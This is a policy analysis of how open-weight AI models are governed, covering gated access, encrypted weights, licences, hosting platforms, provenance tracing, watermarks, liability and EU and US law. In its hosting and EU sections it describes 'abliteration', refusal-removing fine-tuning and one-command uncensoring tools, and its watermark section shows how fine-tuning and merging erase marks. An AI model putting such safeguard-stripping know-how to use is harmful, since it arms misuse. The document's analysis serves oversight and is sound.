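Suppose each user is careful enough to have only a 1% chance of leaking the weights. With 20 users, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. With 200, roughly the number of organisations in Project Glasswing, it is 87%. The real figures are unknown, and users who share the same security software would not fail independently. Still, approving more users makes a leak more likely, even though it also makes access fairer. Glasswing avoids this problem because its members use a hosted model and never receive the weights.

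Meta's first LLaMA model leaked within days of being offered to approved researchers. Tighter vetting would have helped, and a developer could mark each copy to trace a leak to its source, though Tse and colleagues note that people can defeat such marks with some effort. Tracing might deter a careless university, but it would not get the weights back. A developer should therefore offer a gated download only if it could tolerate the model becoming public. Restricting access may still be worthwhile for the months of delay, and because impulsive users are less likely to look for a leaked copy.

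### Locks on downloaded weights

A technical lock would try to keep the developer in control even after people have the file. The most complete version combines encryption with protected hardware:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and distributes the encrypted file, which is useless without a key.
2. The user loads the file onto a machine whose chip has a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read.
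3. The chip sends the developer a signed report that identifies the chip and the software it is running.
4. The developer checks the report and the user's authorisation, then sends the key directly to the protected area.
5. The chip decrypts the weights there, runs the model and gives the user only the answers.

The hardware matters because encryption alone would not stop an authorised user from decrypting the weights and saving an ordinary copy. With both, the developer could refuse keys to a banned user, require software that includes a filter, or prevent unapproved fine-tuning. If keys expired regularly, it could also withdraw the model. A hospital could keep its prompts private by running the model on site, while the developer kept some control.

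Tse and colleagues call parameter-level encryption and key management on graphics chips conceptually promising, but not yet demonstrated at frontier scale. Özcan and colleagues describe Deep-Lock, a method that might let only people with an authorised key modify a model, as early-stage and technically demanding. Protecting a model on a user's chip is also harder than protecting it in the developer's own data centre, because an attacker who owns the chip can spend months trying to break it. An attacker who extracts the decrypted weights could then share an unlocked copy with everyone.

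A working lock would also remove much of what people value in open weights. Researchers could not freely inspect the model, and users would again depend on a supplier that could stop issuing keys. GLM-5.3 can run on Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's, but a locked model would run only on hardware its developer trusted. Using a locked model would be more like renting a closed model installed in the customer's own office. It could be a good product for banks and hospitals, but it would do little for national independence or for people who want to build on a model without permission.

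### Who would get approved?

One objection to all forms of vetted access is that they favour established institutions. A large bank has lawyers to fill in an application and a security department to reassure the developer. A student, a volunteer maintainer or a small company in a poor country may have a better idea but no lawyers or security department. Vetting run by a few companies would also give those companies more power. Elizabeth Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

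The objection is strongest for people who cannot safely identify themselves. Activists had other tools long before language models, so *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published by the Journal of Democracy, exaggerates when it presents open models as the one thing that lets them fight authoritarianism. But a dissident may have good reason not to send a passport to a foreign AI company, and the authorities could pressure a vetting body at home. Even approved users can lose a hosted model for political reasons, as Anthropic's customers did in June.

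To make vetting depend less on status, an independent committee could judge applications by what people plan to do and how they would protect the model, and public money could pay for the secure machines that small groups lack. Developers can also help people who would never pass vetting. Z.ai's scanning programme, for example, lets a maintainer benefit from a capable model without holding its weights or running a security department. Neither approach helps someone who needs to remain anonymous.

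Restricting only the most dangerous models would better serve an activist who wants to translate documents or summarise leaked files in private. That work does not require a model that can break into browsers, and Özcan and colleagues would leave most models free to download. They also suggest that developers help communities use existing open models instead of always releasing more powerful ones. This works as long as the free models are good enough for ordinary purposes and restrictions depend on a model's danger instead of its general ability. It would fail if developers could not separate the two, because the most useful models would then be restricted too. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open access, which would leave most of the world without them.

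## Who can police a model after its weights are public?

After a developer publishes a model's weights, others do most of the policing. Hosting platforms can take down copies, cloud companies can turn customers away, and police can arrest people who commit crimes with the model. None of them can see what someone does with a model on a private computer, so their control depends largely on whether the model is small enough to run on one.

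### Licences

Developers can forbid certain uses in a model's licence, but many don't. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of 500 leading models had permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which do not restrict what people use a model for. Another 17.8% had custom licences with an acceptable-use policy, and 3.4% were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate use policy. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, so someone who illegally uses it to write ransomware does not breach the licence.

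If a licence forbids harmful uses, usually only the developer can sue over a breach, because a victim of fraud, for example, is not a party to the licence. The developer would have to discover the misuse, identify the person responsible and find a court with jurisdiction over them. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since they are produced by a training program rather than written by a person.

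Restrictions also tend to disappear as people adapt a model. Responsible AI Licences, which set rules on how a model may be used, require anyone who publishes a derivative to pass those rules on. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) notes that the restrictions in Llama and Gemma licences generally carry over to derivatives too. But people often leave them out. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using an October 2025 snapshot of 2.1 million model repositories on Hugging Face. The study mapped about a million links between models and their parents, then traced 1,916 models with ethical restrictions through 133,812 descendants.

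The share of descendants that still publicly showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps, where a step is one round of fine-tuning, merging, compression or similar change. If $R(h)$ is the share left after $h$ steps, then starting from 100%,

$$R(h) \approx 2^{-h/1.31}$$

This gives about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 12% after four. Xu and colleagues also checked whether an outsider could work out from public documents which rules applied to a model. This was possible for 38% of models one step from the source, but only 9% of those seven steps away.

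A derived model inherits its parent's weights automatically, but the parent's licence carries over only if someone restates it. Licence terms persist better in ordinary software. When Xu and colleagues followed strict licences through Python packages, the terms loosened over the first two steps and then roughly levelled off, because each package lists its dependencies in a machine-readable form.

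Restrictions are lost even more often when someone builds a model into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in 35.5% of such cases, developers dropped restrictive clauses by applying a permissive licence. According to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), licences written specifically for AI were kept in only 4.2% of such cases.

A platform could fix some of this. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule that gives an unlabelled model its ancestors' terms. At least 80% of models still became impossible to audit after seven steps unless the platform enforced the rule for at least half of the unlabelled models, partly because many had no ancestor with a known licence. Requiring a declaration for every model, with restrictive terms as the default, worked better. At 75% enforcement, it delayed the 80% point to about 20 steps.

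The original license terms still apply. As Xu and colleagues point out, a legal duty can remain after the label stating it is gone, but a company that downloads a model several generations removed from Llama may not know the duty exists.

Licence terms will not stop a ransomware gang, but they work better on large companies, which have lawyers and a reputation to protect. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 each have a term aimed only at large companies. Moonshot's requires attribution from commercial users above a certain size (Willison, 2026).

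### Hosting platforms

A hosting platform can see every file it stores, who uploaded it and how often people download it. It can delete the file, close the account, or require people to identify themselves or accept conditions before downloading.

Hugging Face nevertheless hosts thousands of models whose safeguards have been deliberately removed. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 by searching for the words "uncensored" and "abliterated". An "abliterated" model is one in which someone has suppressed the internal signal that makes it refuse. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched more thoroughly, covering January 2024 to early March 2026, and found 3,471 original uncensored models, plus 8,164 copies that other people had compressed to run on ordinary computers. A language model classified the models and no one checked its accuracy, so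 the exact totals are uncertain.

Making these models used to require some understanding of their internals. In late 2025, someone released a free tool that reduced the job to a single command. 10a Labs found that output rose from about 89 original models a month to 338.

Many people want uncensored models for harmless reasons, such as writing fiction or avoiding pointless refusals. 10a Labs looked at 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended them, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve good or bad purposes.

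Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but removing a model's refusals does not by itself show that someone designed it for any of these purposes. In early October 2026, the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive hacking. The following month, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the same uploader still had another GLM-5.3 model without safeguards on the site, behind a gate that asked users to accept conditions. Other uploaders' models advertised for attacks also remained. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

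An uploader can easily evade a rule based on advertised purpose by changing the description and keeping the weights. Platforms could instead test what a model does, but a good tool for authorised security testing would fail many of the same tests as a criminal one. For the most capable hacking models, platforms could reasonably ban altered copies that lack safeguards, whatever their descriptions say, and let professionals get them through a vetted channel. That would inconvenience some honest users, and Hugging Face has shown no sign of wanting to do it.

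Removing one repository often leaves the model available elsewhere. 10a Labs calculated that other people repackage each uncensored original 2.4 times on average. Some copies are on Ollama, a separate service where people can install a model with one command. Three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies. One of these accounts, with 936 copies, later disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies made from its files persist.

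Because so much of the copying goes through three accounts, acting against them would reach more models than pursuing more than a thousand original producers. But one of the three has converted over 26,000 models, only 6% of which are uncensored, so closing it would remove a lot of harmless work. Others could probably also copy its largely automated methods before long.

The largest removal so far came in May 2025, when Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the site cited new laws and pressure from payment processors. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified over 34,000 downloadable models made to produce pictures of identifiable people, nearly all of them on Civitai, with more than 15 million downloads. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable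 deepfake image generators* said the ban would remove all 35,000 or so models in its study.

Users organised an archive before Civitai's deadline. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later found over 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, about a seventh of the number Civitai was due to remove, though more may have gone to places nobody counted. The ban did not destroy the models, but it made them harder to find, and Civitai no longer offered a huge catalogue of them. It also showed that card payment companies can pressure a platform, at least one that needs their services.

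Hugging Face has had similar trouble with tools that edit photographs. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by the watchdog AI Forensics in which seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman when plainly asked. A platform can hardly claim it is unable to detect such tools when an outside group did so with ordinary prompts.

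Taking down a dangerous model can still slow its spread, and the UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers also offer a safer replacement. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that there is a difference between criminals removing safeguards themselves and a site offering altered models to everyone.

### How much computing does a model need?

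People who already have the weights no longer need a hosting platform, but they do need a computer with enough memory to run the model. A rough estimate takes one multiplication:

$$\text{memory in GB} \approx \text{parameters in billions} \times \text{bytes per parameter}$$

Developers commonly store each parameter, or weight, in two bytes. Compression can reduce this to one byte or half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. The model also needs working memory for the conversation, so these figures are minimums.

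| Model | Parameters | At 2 bytes each | At 1 byte each | At half a byte each | What could hold the smallest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| Medium model | 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB | A good personal computer |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 1,506 GB | 753 GB | 377 GB | One large server |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | Several servers linked together |

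*Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper about attacks that remove safeguards, gives the parameter counts for the two named models. According to Willison, K3's download is 1.56 terabytes, slightly larger than the table's estimate. Holding it in memory would take at least 20 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 GB each. K3 uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text, which saves computation, but the machine still needs access to all of them.

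Outsiders cannot police a 30-billion-parameter model running on a home computer, and the same is probably true of most uncensored models. 10a Labs found that 41% of the entries it collected had between three and eight billion parameters, so they need at most about 4 GB when heavily compressed. Image generators are also often small enough to run on a gaming computer, and Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation's observation that people who make child abuse images prefer open models partly because they can run them offline.

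Most people who want to use K3, by contrast, need a cloud company. GLM-5.2 is in between. Its smallest version would fit on one server, or on a few very expensive desktop machines with 512 GB of memory. A student is unlikely to own that hardware, but a successful ransomware gang could buy it.

For now, customer checks by cloud companies could therefore help limit misuse of the largest models, including those best at hacking. They would do almost nothing to stop fake nude pictures. The checks will cover fewer capable models if developers learn to fit K3's abilities into a smaller one. Someone willing to wait can already avoid the checks by running a large model very slowly on smaller hardware.

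### What can a cloud company see?

Some cloud companies rent out whole machines. They know who pays, which chips the customer uses and for how long, but they usually don't look at what the customer runs, and many customers would leave if they did. Other companies host a model themselves and sell access to it. They receive every prompt, so they can filter requests much as a closed model's developer can.

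With know-your-customer checks, which banks use against money laundering, a provider would verify customers' identities before renting them powerful computers. The UK AI Security Institute lists these checks among the ways to manage open models. They would make it easier to find a suspect after misuse and might deter some people. But a verified name reveals little about a customer's intentions, and a determined criminal can use a stolen identity, a front company or a provider in a country without such checks.

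In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with malicious hacking. The rule never took effect.

Even if it had, it would have been a poor fit for open weights. The reporting duty covered training a large model, and someone who downloads K3 doesn't need to train one. American customers would also have faced no identity check. A better rule would cover anyone renting enough hardware to run the largest models, wherever they live, while exempting the small machines that most businesses rent. Providers would still have to keep customers' data private, or hospitals and law firms would lose one of the main benefits of running their own model.

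*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that governments control AI through the chips instead. It argues that weights are more like encryption software, which spreads easily, than uranium centrifuges, which inspectors can find and count. The paper also warns that governments could use these controls for censorship, and calls for independent audits, public logs, agreement among several countries before anyone activates a restriction, and powers that expire unless renewed.

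The comparison with centrifuges is fair for a cluster that can run K3, but not for the millions of laptops and gaming computers that can run smaller models. A control strict enough to cover those machines would give somebody power over a large share of the world's personal computers, which seems far worse than the problem it would solve.

### Tracing a model to its parent

Knowing where a suspicious model came from helps an enforcer act on it, but uploaders may not say or may lie. Researchers have developed several ways to trace a model's origin, and which ones an enforcer can use depends on how much access it has to the model.

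A hosting platform has the weights, so it can compare them directly. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) breaks each model's weights into two kinds of pattern. The sizes of the numbers help separate model families, and their directions help distinguish close relatives.

An investigator facing a hosted service may see only its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for whether one model was derived from another, which gives both the same prompts and checks whether their answers agree more often than those of unrelated models would. Across more than 600 models, none with more than four billion parameters, the test identified 80% to 90% of the true derivatives, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were derivatives. That is accurate enough to decide which models deserve a closer look, but one wrong accusation in every ten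 or twenty is too many for automatic removal.

Working out a whole family tree, including which model came first, is harder. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses the fact that fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to its training examples, an effect its descendants partly inherit. The method identified the correct parent 74% of the time when the researchers had the actual fine-tuning examples, but an uploader trying to hide a model's origin would not supply them.

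Heavy modification can also cause these methods to misidentify a model. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) could usually identify an image model's family from its pictures. But versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 heavily retrained for a new style looked closer to Stable Diffusion 2.1 in 359 of 360 tests. Telling one community version from another also became harder as the number of candidates grew.

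A developer can make a model easier to trace by fingerprinting it before release. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) does this by training a model to organise its conclusions in particular ways when it discusses a chosen subject. The owner can later ask a suspected copy ordinary questions on that subject and check whether the patterns appear more often than chance would explain. This worked in all 57 combinations of model and condition tested, with no false alarms among the unmarked models. These results are excellent, but other safeguards have also done very well in their inventors' tests and later failed when other people tested them.

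### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. Closed services usually add it as the model generates each word, but anyone running an open-weight model can switch that step off, so researchers have tried to build the watermark into the weights.

Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, describe an existing method called GaussMark, which adds a small amount of secret random noise to some of the weights. To check a text, the developer calculates

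$$\psi = \frac{\langle \xi, g \rangle}{\sigma \lVert g \rVert_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_{\theta}\log p_{\theta}(y)$$

- $\xi$ is the secret noise, and $\sigma$ is its typical size.
- $y$ is the text, and $p_{\theta}(y)$ is the probability that the original model, without the noise, would write it.
- $g$ records how that probability (on a logarithmic scale) would change if someone slightly increased each of the selected weights $\theta$.
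- $\langle \xi, g \rangle$ multiplies each item of noise by the matching item in $g$ and adds up the results. $\lVert g \rVert_2$ is the overall length of $g$, so dividing by it keeps the score on a standard scale.

If a text is unrelated to the secret noise, its score follows the standard bell curve and exceeds 1.64 only 5% of the time. A much higher score suggests that the watermarked model wrote the text.

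In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether such watermarks survive common changes to open models. They used the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and generated 100 short texts after each change. The table shows how many of these texts they detected, using a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unmarked texts. The second method distils the watermark from an already watermarked model.

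| Change to the model | GaussMark | Distilled watermark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to half a byte per weight | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 68% | 50% |
| 500 steps of full fine-tuning on general web text | 48% | 35% |
| 2,500 steps of the same | 29% | 22% |
| 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on mathematics | 66% | 55% |

Ordinary fine-tuning therefore removes much of the watermark unintentionally. A detector that misses seven in ten marked texts is of little use for determining whether a single phishing email came from a particular model. It could still help identify the model behind a hosted service. If it flags 29 of 100 answers from the service, when it should flag only about five of 100 unmarked texts, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

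Newer watermarks are designed to last longer. Zhao and colleagues train the model to carry a stronger GaussMark signal while still writing well, and report that the mark survived the changes they tested. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) introduces the first such watermark designed to survive when the model is merged with others. *OpenStamp* (2026) measures detection over up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning meant to erase the mark. An attacker can still train for longer or choose a model that never had a watermark.

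The UK AI Security Institute compares model tracing to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, which is useful even though criminals can wear gloves. It thinks the main obstacle is getting platforms to build tracing into their systems. Hugging Face could, for example, compare each upload with well-known models and attach the parent model's licence and safety warnings. But a prosecutor has to identify the person who used the model, which even a perfect match would not do.

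### Criminal law and liability

Someone who breaks into a hospital's computers commits the same crime whether a person or GLM-5.3 wrote the code, so existing law applies without a special rule about weights. Police can look for the suspect as usual, through payments, messages and seized devices. But enforcement mostly comes after the harm, and the offender may live in a country that will not extradite them.

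Laws against harmful tools let police act before anyone uses the tools. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, makes it an offence to possess, make, adapt or supply an image generator made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, with a sentence of up to five years. A person who fine-tunes an ordinary image model for this purpose and shares the result could be guilty even if somebody else makes all the images.

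The offence covers models "made or adapted" to create illegal images. It would not normally cover a general image model that someone could misuse, so it does not threaten everyone who publishes or downloads one. It also leaves a gap for models that have lost their safeguards but have no obvious criminal purpose. Testing whether a model can produce illegal images can itself mean creating them, so the British government added a way for approved developers and child-protection groups to test models lawfully.

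It would be harder to write a similar law for hacking models, because security testers need them too. Since 2006, Britain's Computer Misuse Act has dealt with this by making it an offence to supply a hacking tool if the supplier intends it to be used for a crime or believes it is likely to be. The offence could cover an uploader who advertises a model to ransomware gangs, but it would be hard to prove against someone who offers the same weights for research.

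A victim could also sue. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that companies that distribute open models commercially should bear a fair share of responsibility for foreseeable harm, and cites the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it is more likely to cover a company selling a service than a hobbyist giving away a model.

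Some businesses sell access to models without safeguards. 10a Labs describes how Venice.ai, which also offers many ordinary models, commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model. Other people then made 73 repackaged copies. A company like this has an address and a bank account, so a court can reach it much more easily than an anonymous uploader. It is less clear that the company should be held liable for a particular crime, since its customers may have used the model lawfully and somebody else may have committed the crime with one of the copies.

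The victim would also have to show which model contributed to the harm and that something was wrong with it. Casper and colleagues warn that open models often pass between many parties in several countries, which makes accountability hard to establish. Suppose one person publishes a safe model, another removes its refusals, a third compresses it and a fourth uses it for fraud. The person who committed the fraud clearly deserves punishment, and the one who removed the refusals may deserve some blame. Holding the original developer fully liable would usually be unfair, unless it ignored clear evidence that people could easily use the model to cause serious harm.

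### Incident reports

Enforcers need to find out when something has gone wrong. Closed-model companies can search their own records, but much of what the public knows about open models comes from journalists and researchers. For example, the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, is largely a machine-written summary of news about AI Forensics' findings. Together, such entries can reveal that a type of harm is spreading, but they will miss incidents that never reach the press.

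NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on monitoring AI systems in use, identifies gaps that include scattered logs and weak arrangements for sharing information. Open weights make both problems worse. A dozen companies may host the same model, each with its own records, and people running it privately may keep none. The developer often learns of a fault only if a user chooses to report it.

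A shared reporting system could help with misuse that companies can see. Hosts could report serious cases along with the exact version of the model, the model it was derived from if known, and whether anyone had altered its safeguards. Platforms could then look for other copies, and developers could check whether their next model has the same weakness. Hosts would need some legal protection for honest reports, or their lawyers would advise them to say as little as possible. Investigators would still depend on seizing the computer for crimes committed on private machines.

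## What do laws require of developers who release weights?

Criminal law applies to people who misuse a model, while the rules for developers mostly concern what they do before and during a release. The rules described here, from the European Union, the United States and China, do not forbid companies to publish a capable model's weights or require a licence first. The EU has the most detailed rules for open models. The US and China mostly regulate developers or services, whether or not the weights are public.

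### What does the EU require of ordinary open models?

The EU's AI Act places most duties on a model's provider, usually the company that develops it and first makes it available in the EU. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) count uploading a model to a public download site as making it available, wherever the developer is based. The provider is the developer rather than the site, so Z.ai, not Hugging Face, is responsible for GLM-5.3.

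The Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. It exempts free and open-source models from some duties unless they pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. The table combines the current text of the European Commission's *Article 53* with the Act's other duties for providers.

| Duty | Free and open-source model | The same, with systemic risk |
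|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Lifted | Applies |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Lifted | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Lifted | Applies |
| Adopt a policy for complying with copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
| Test for systemic risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model | Does not apply | Applies |

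The Commission explains that a developer who publishes a model's weights and describes its architecture and use is already fairly transparent. But the weights reveal little about the training data, so the two duties about copyright and training content still apply.

To qualify, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. Licences that allow only research, or that require large companies to buy a separate licence, do not qualify. A model that people can reach only through the developer's own paid or advertising-funded site does not qualify either. The developer may still verify users' identities for security, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly, for instance by country. Some gated downloads could therefore qualify, provided approved users may redistribute the model.

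The Commission also accepts licence terms that forbid seriously dangerous uses, if the terms are proportionate and based on objective criteria. The Open Source Initiative's definition, the best-known private standard, does not allow such terms, so a model can be open source under EU law without meeting that definition.

GLM-5.2's MIT licence should easily meet the Commission's test. GLM-5.3's licence is a harder case because it requires very large companies that sell access to models to pass a security review by Z.ai. The Commission objects to restrictions triggered by the number of users and to terms that unfairly single out some users, though Z.ai could call the review a safety measure. The review would be easier to defend if it also applied to smaller companies that sell access.

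### Why do the most capable open models lose the exemption?

Publishing weights can replace some documentation, but it does not show whether the developer tested if the model could help someone make biological weapons. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives developers of models with systemic risk extra duties, including adversarial testing, and makes no exception for open models.

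A model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A common estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

- $C$ is the number of operations.
- $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token.
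- $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on.

Training a model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token on 15 trillion tokens takes about $3.6\times10^{24}$ operations, roughly a third of the threshold, even if the whole model has hundreds of billions of parameters. An efficient developer could build a strong model without triggering the presumption. The Commission can still designate such a model itself, but only after becoming aware of it.

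A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold. Developers plan their computing in advance, so they will often know this before training ends. They can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but they must supply the evidence. They cannot avoid the classification by pointing to safeguards. Filtering virology out of the training data, for example, would help a developer meet its duty to reduce risk but would not remove that duty.

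The Commission says that "most advanced" is not a fixed level of capability. As closed models improve, an open model several months behind them could fall out of the category even if it is more dangerous than anything available when the Act passed. Developers who judge a release only against existing models have the same problem, because their baseline also moves. The compute threshold partly prevents this because it stays the same until the Commission changes it, but it covers a growing number of models. In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the people who drafted the detailed safety rules said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow them.

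### What does the Code of Practice ask of an open developer?

Those detailed rules are in the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that do not sign must demonstrate compliance in another adequate way. Özcan and colleagues cite a report that Mistral, the French developer known for open models, had committed to the Code.

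Signatories identify a model's systemic risks, test the model, and may release it only if they decide the risks are acceptable. That decision must include a safety margin in case people get around the safeguards or the model becomes more capable after testing.

The Code also requires safeguards to be robust enough for the way the developer plans to distribute the model, including against attacks such as hostile fine-tuning. Signatories must report the model's risk both with its safeguards in place and when testers elicit its full capabilities. They must normally also give independent evaluators a version with as few safeguards as possible.

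For an open model, this comes close to requiring worst-case testing. A developer could hardly argue that refusals make a dangerous model acceptable when others can train them away in minutes. On a strict reading, the Code would stop signatories from releasing the weights of any model that is safe only because of its refusals. This is not explicit in the Code, however, and the Commission may require less.

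Many of the Code's other measures assume that the developer runs the model. Tse and colleagues found the same problem when they adapted a general risk framework to open weights. The framework's main tools for medium-risk models were identity checks, filters on a hosted service and oversight of where people deploy the model. Open release affects the Code's measures as follows.

| Measure in the Code | What an open developer can do |
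|---|---|
| Filter the training data | Do it in full, before release |
| Train the model to refuse | Do it, but anyone with the weights can undo it |
| Filter prompts and answers | Do it only on its own service |
| Open access in stages | Do it until the weights are public |
| Monitor the model after release | Collect feedback and search public forums, code repositories and known malware |
| Withdraw or recall the model | Take down its own copies, but not other people's |
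| Protect the weights from theft | Do it until publication, when the duty ends |

The Code partly allows for this. It lists delaying the publication of weights as a possible safeguard, and several of its examples of monitoring don't require seeing how people use a model privately. Özcan and colleagues say the Code encourages open developers to focus on taking precautions before release, providing clear documentation and warning the companies that build on their models.

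Its timetable suits closed models better than open ones. Signatories must give the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. If the office believes they are acting in good faith, they can submit a shorter report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. By the time a regulator finds a serious mistake, thousands of people may already have downloaded an open model. Developers of open models should have to submit the full report some weeks before releasing the weights, which would take little extra work if they have already done the tests.

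### What happens if an open developer breaks the EU's rules?

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. This grace period covers DeepSeek's original R1, released in January 2025, but not Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

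Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A restriction could end a closed model's use in Europe, but for an open model it would mainly affect the big platforms and companies.

The Commission's known inquiries in late 2026 concerned closed-model companies. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, how these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk also describes an open letter urging the EU to check more of what developers say about themselves, such as how much computing they used. Such checks would help with open models, because outsiders can test published weights but cannot tell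 from them how much computing went into training.

Open developers outside Europe can also clearly exclude the EU from the places where people may use their model. If a European company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The company would have to meet a provider's obligations for a model it did not train, perhaps without the records it needs.

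### When does someone who modifies a model become its provider?

In the Commission's view, a person who changes someone else's model becomes its legal provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, a change meets this test if it uses more than a third as much computing as the original training.

Removing safeguards takes nowhere near that much. The most demanding attack in the *Deep Ignorance* study used about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on models trained on 550 billion. For the same model, computing is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the share is

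$$\frac{C_{\text{change}}}{C_{\text{original}}}\approx\frac{0.3\text{ billion}}{550\text{ billion}}\approx 0.05\%$$

The attacker would need about 600 times as much training to reach a third. Merging two models or suppressing the internal signal behind refusals may require hardly any training.

The one-third figure is only indicative, and the broader test refers to changes in systemic risk. A regulator could therefore argue that a person who removes a dangerous model's safeguards has significantly changed its risk, even if this took little computing. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and then names the one-third threshold. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

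A modifier who crossed the threshold might still have no obligations, because the Act covers models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Giving a model away can count as commercial activity, but the Act probably wouldn't cover a hobbyist who uploads one for fun. A company that became the provider of a modified systemic-risk model would have to notify the Commission and do the same safety work as the original developer.

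The high threshold protects hospitals, schools and small firms that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but it doesn't cover people who cheaply make a model more dangerous. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn that such changes can make rules on the original developer ineffective, and they consider placing duties directly on modifiers. A narrow duty might work, such as a ban on publishing versions of the most capable models with their safeguards removed. A general duty would burden thousands of honest modifiers and be almost impossible to enforce against anonymous ones.

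The Commission justifies its threshold by saying that original developers cannot reasonably foresee how very large changes will affect a model's risk, which implies that they should foresee the effects of small changes. Anyone who publishes a capable model today knows that somebody will remove its refusals, so the developer's risk assessment should cover the model without them.

### State laws in the US

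California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It has no exemption for open weights. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing the weights. All covered developers must publish basic information about a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of those risks.

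The law's text thus treats open and closed models alike, but its effects differ. A large developer's framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights, and that part no longer applies once the developer publishes them. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. An open developer may never discover an incident on someone else's machine, so it will probably have less to report. The $500 million revenue threshold may also favour open developers, because a start-up that trains a frontier model with investors' money and gives it away could remain below it for years, though Meta could not.

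New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar and take effect at the start of 2027. Both are aimed at large frontier developers, and whether a developer has the main duties depends more on its size than on how it releases its models. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. That deadline will help most when a company can see how people use its model.

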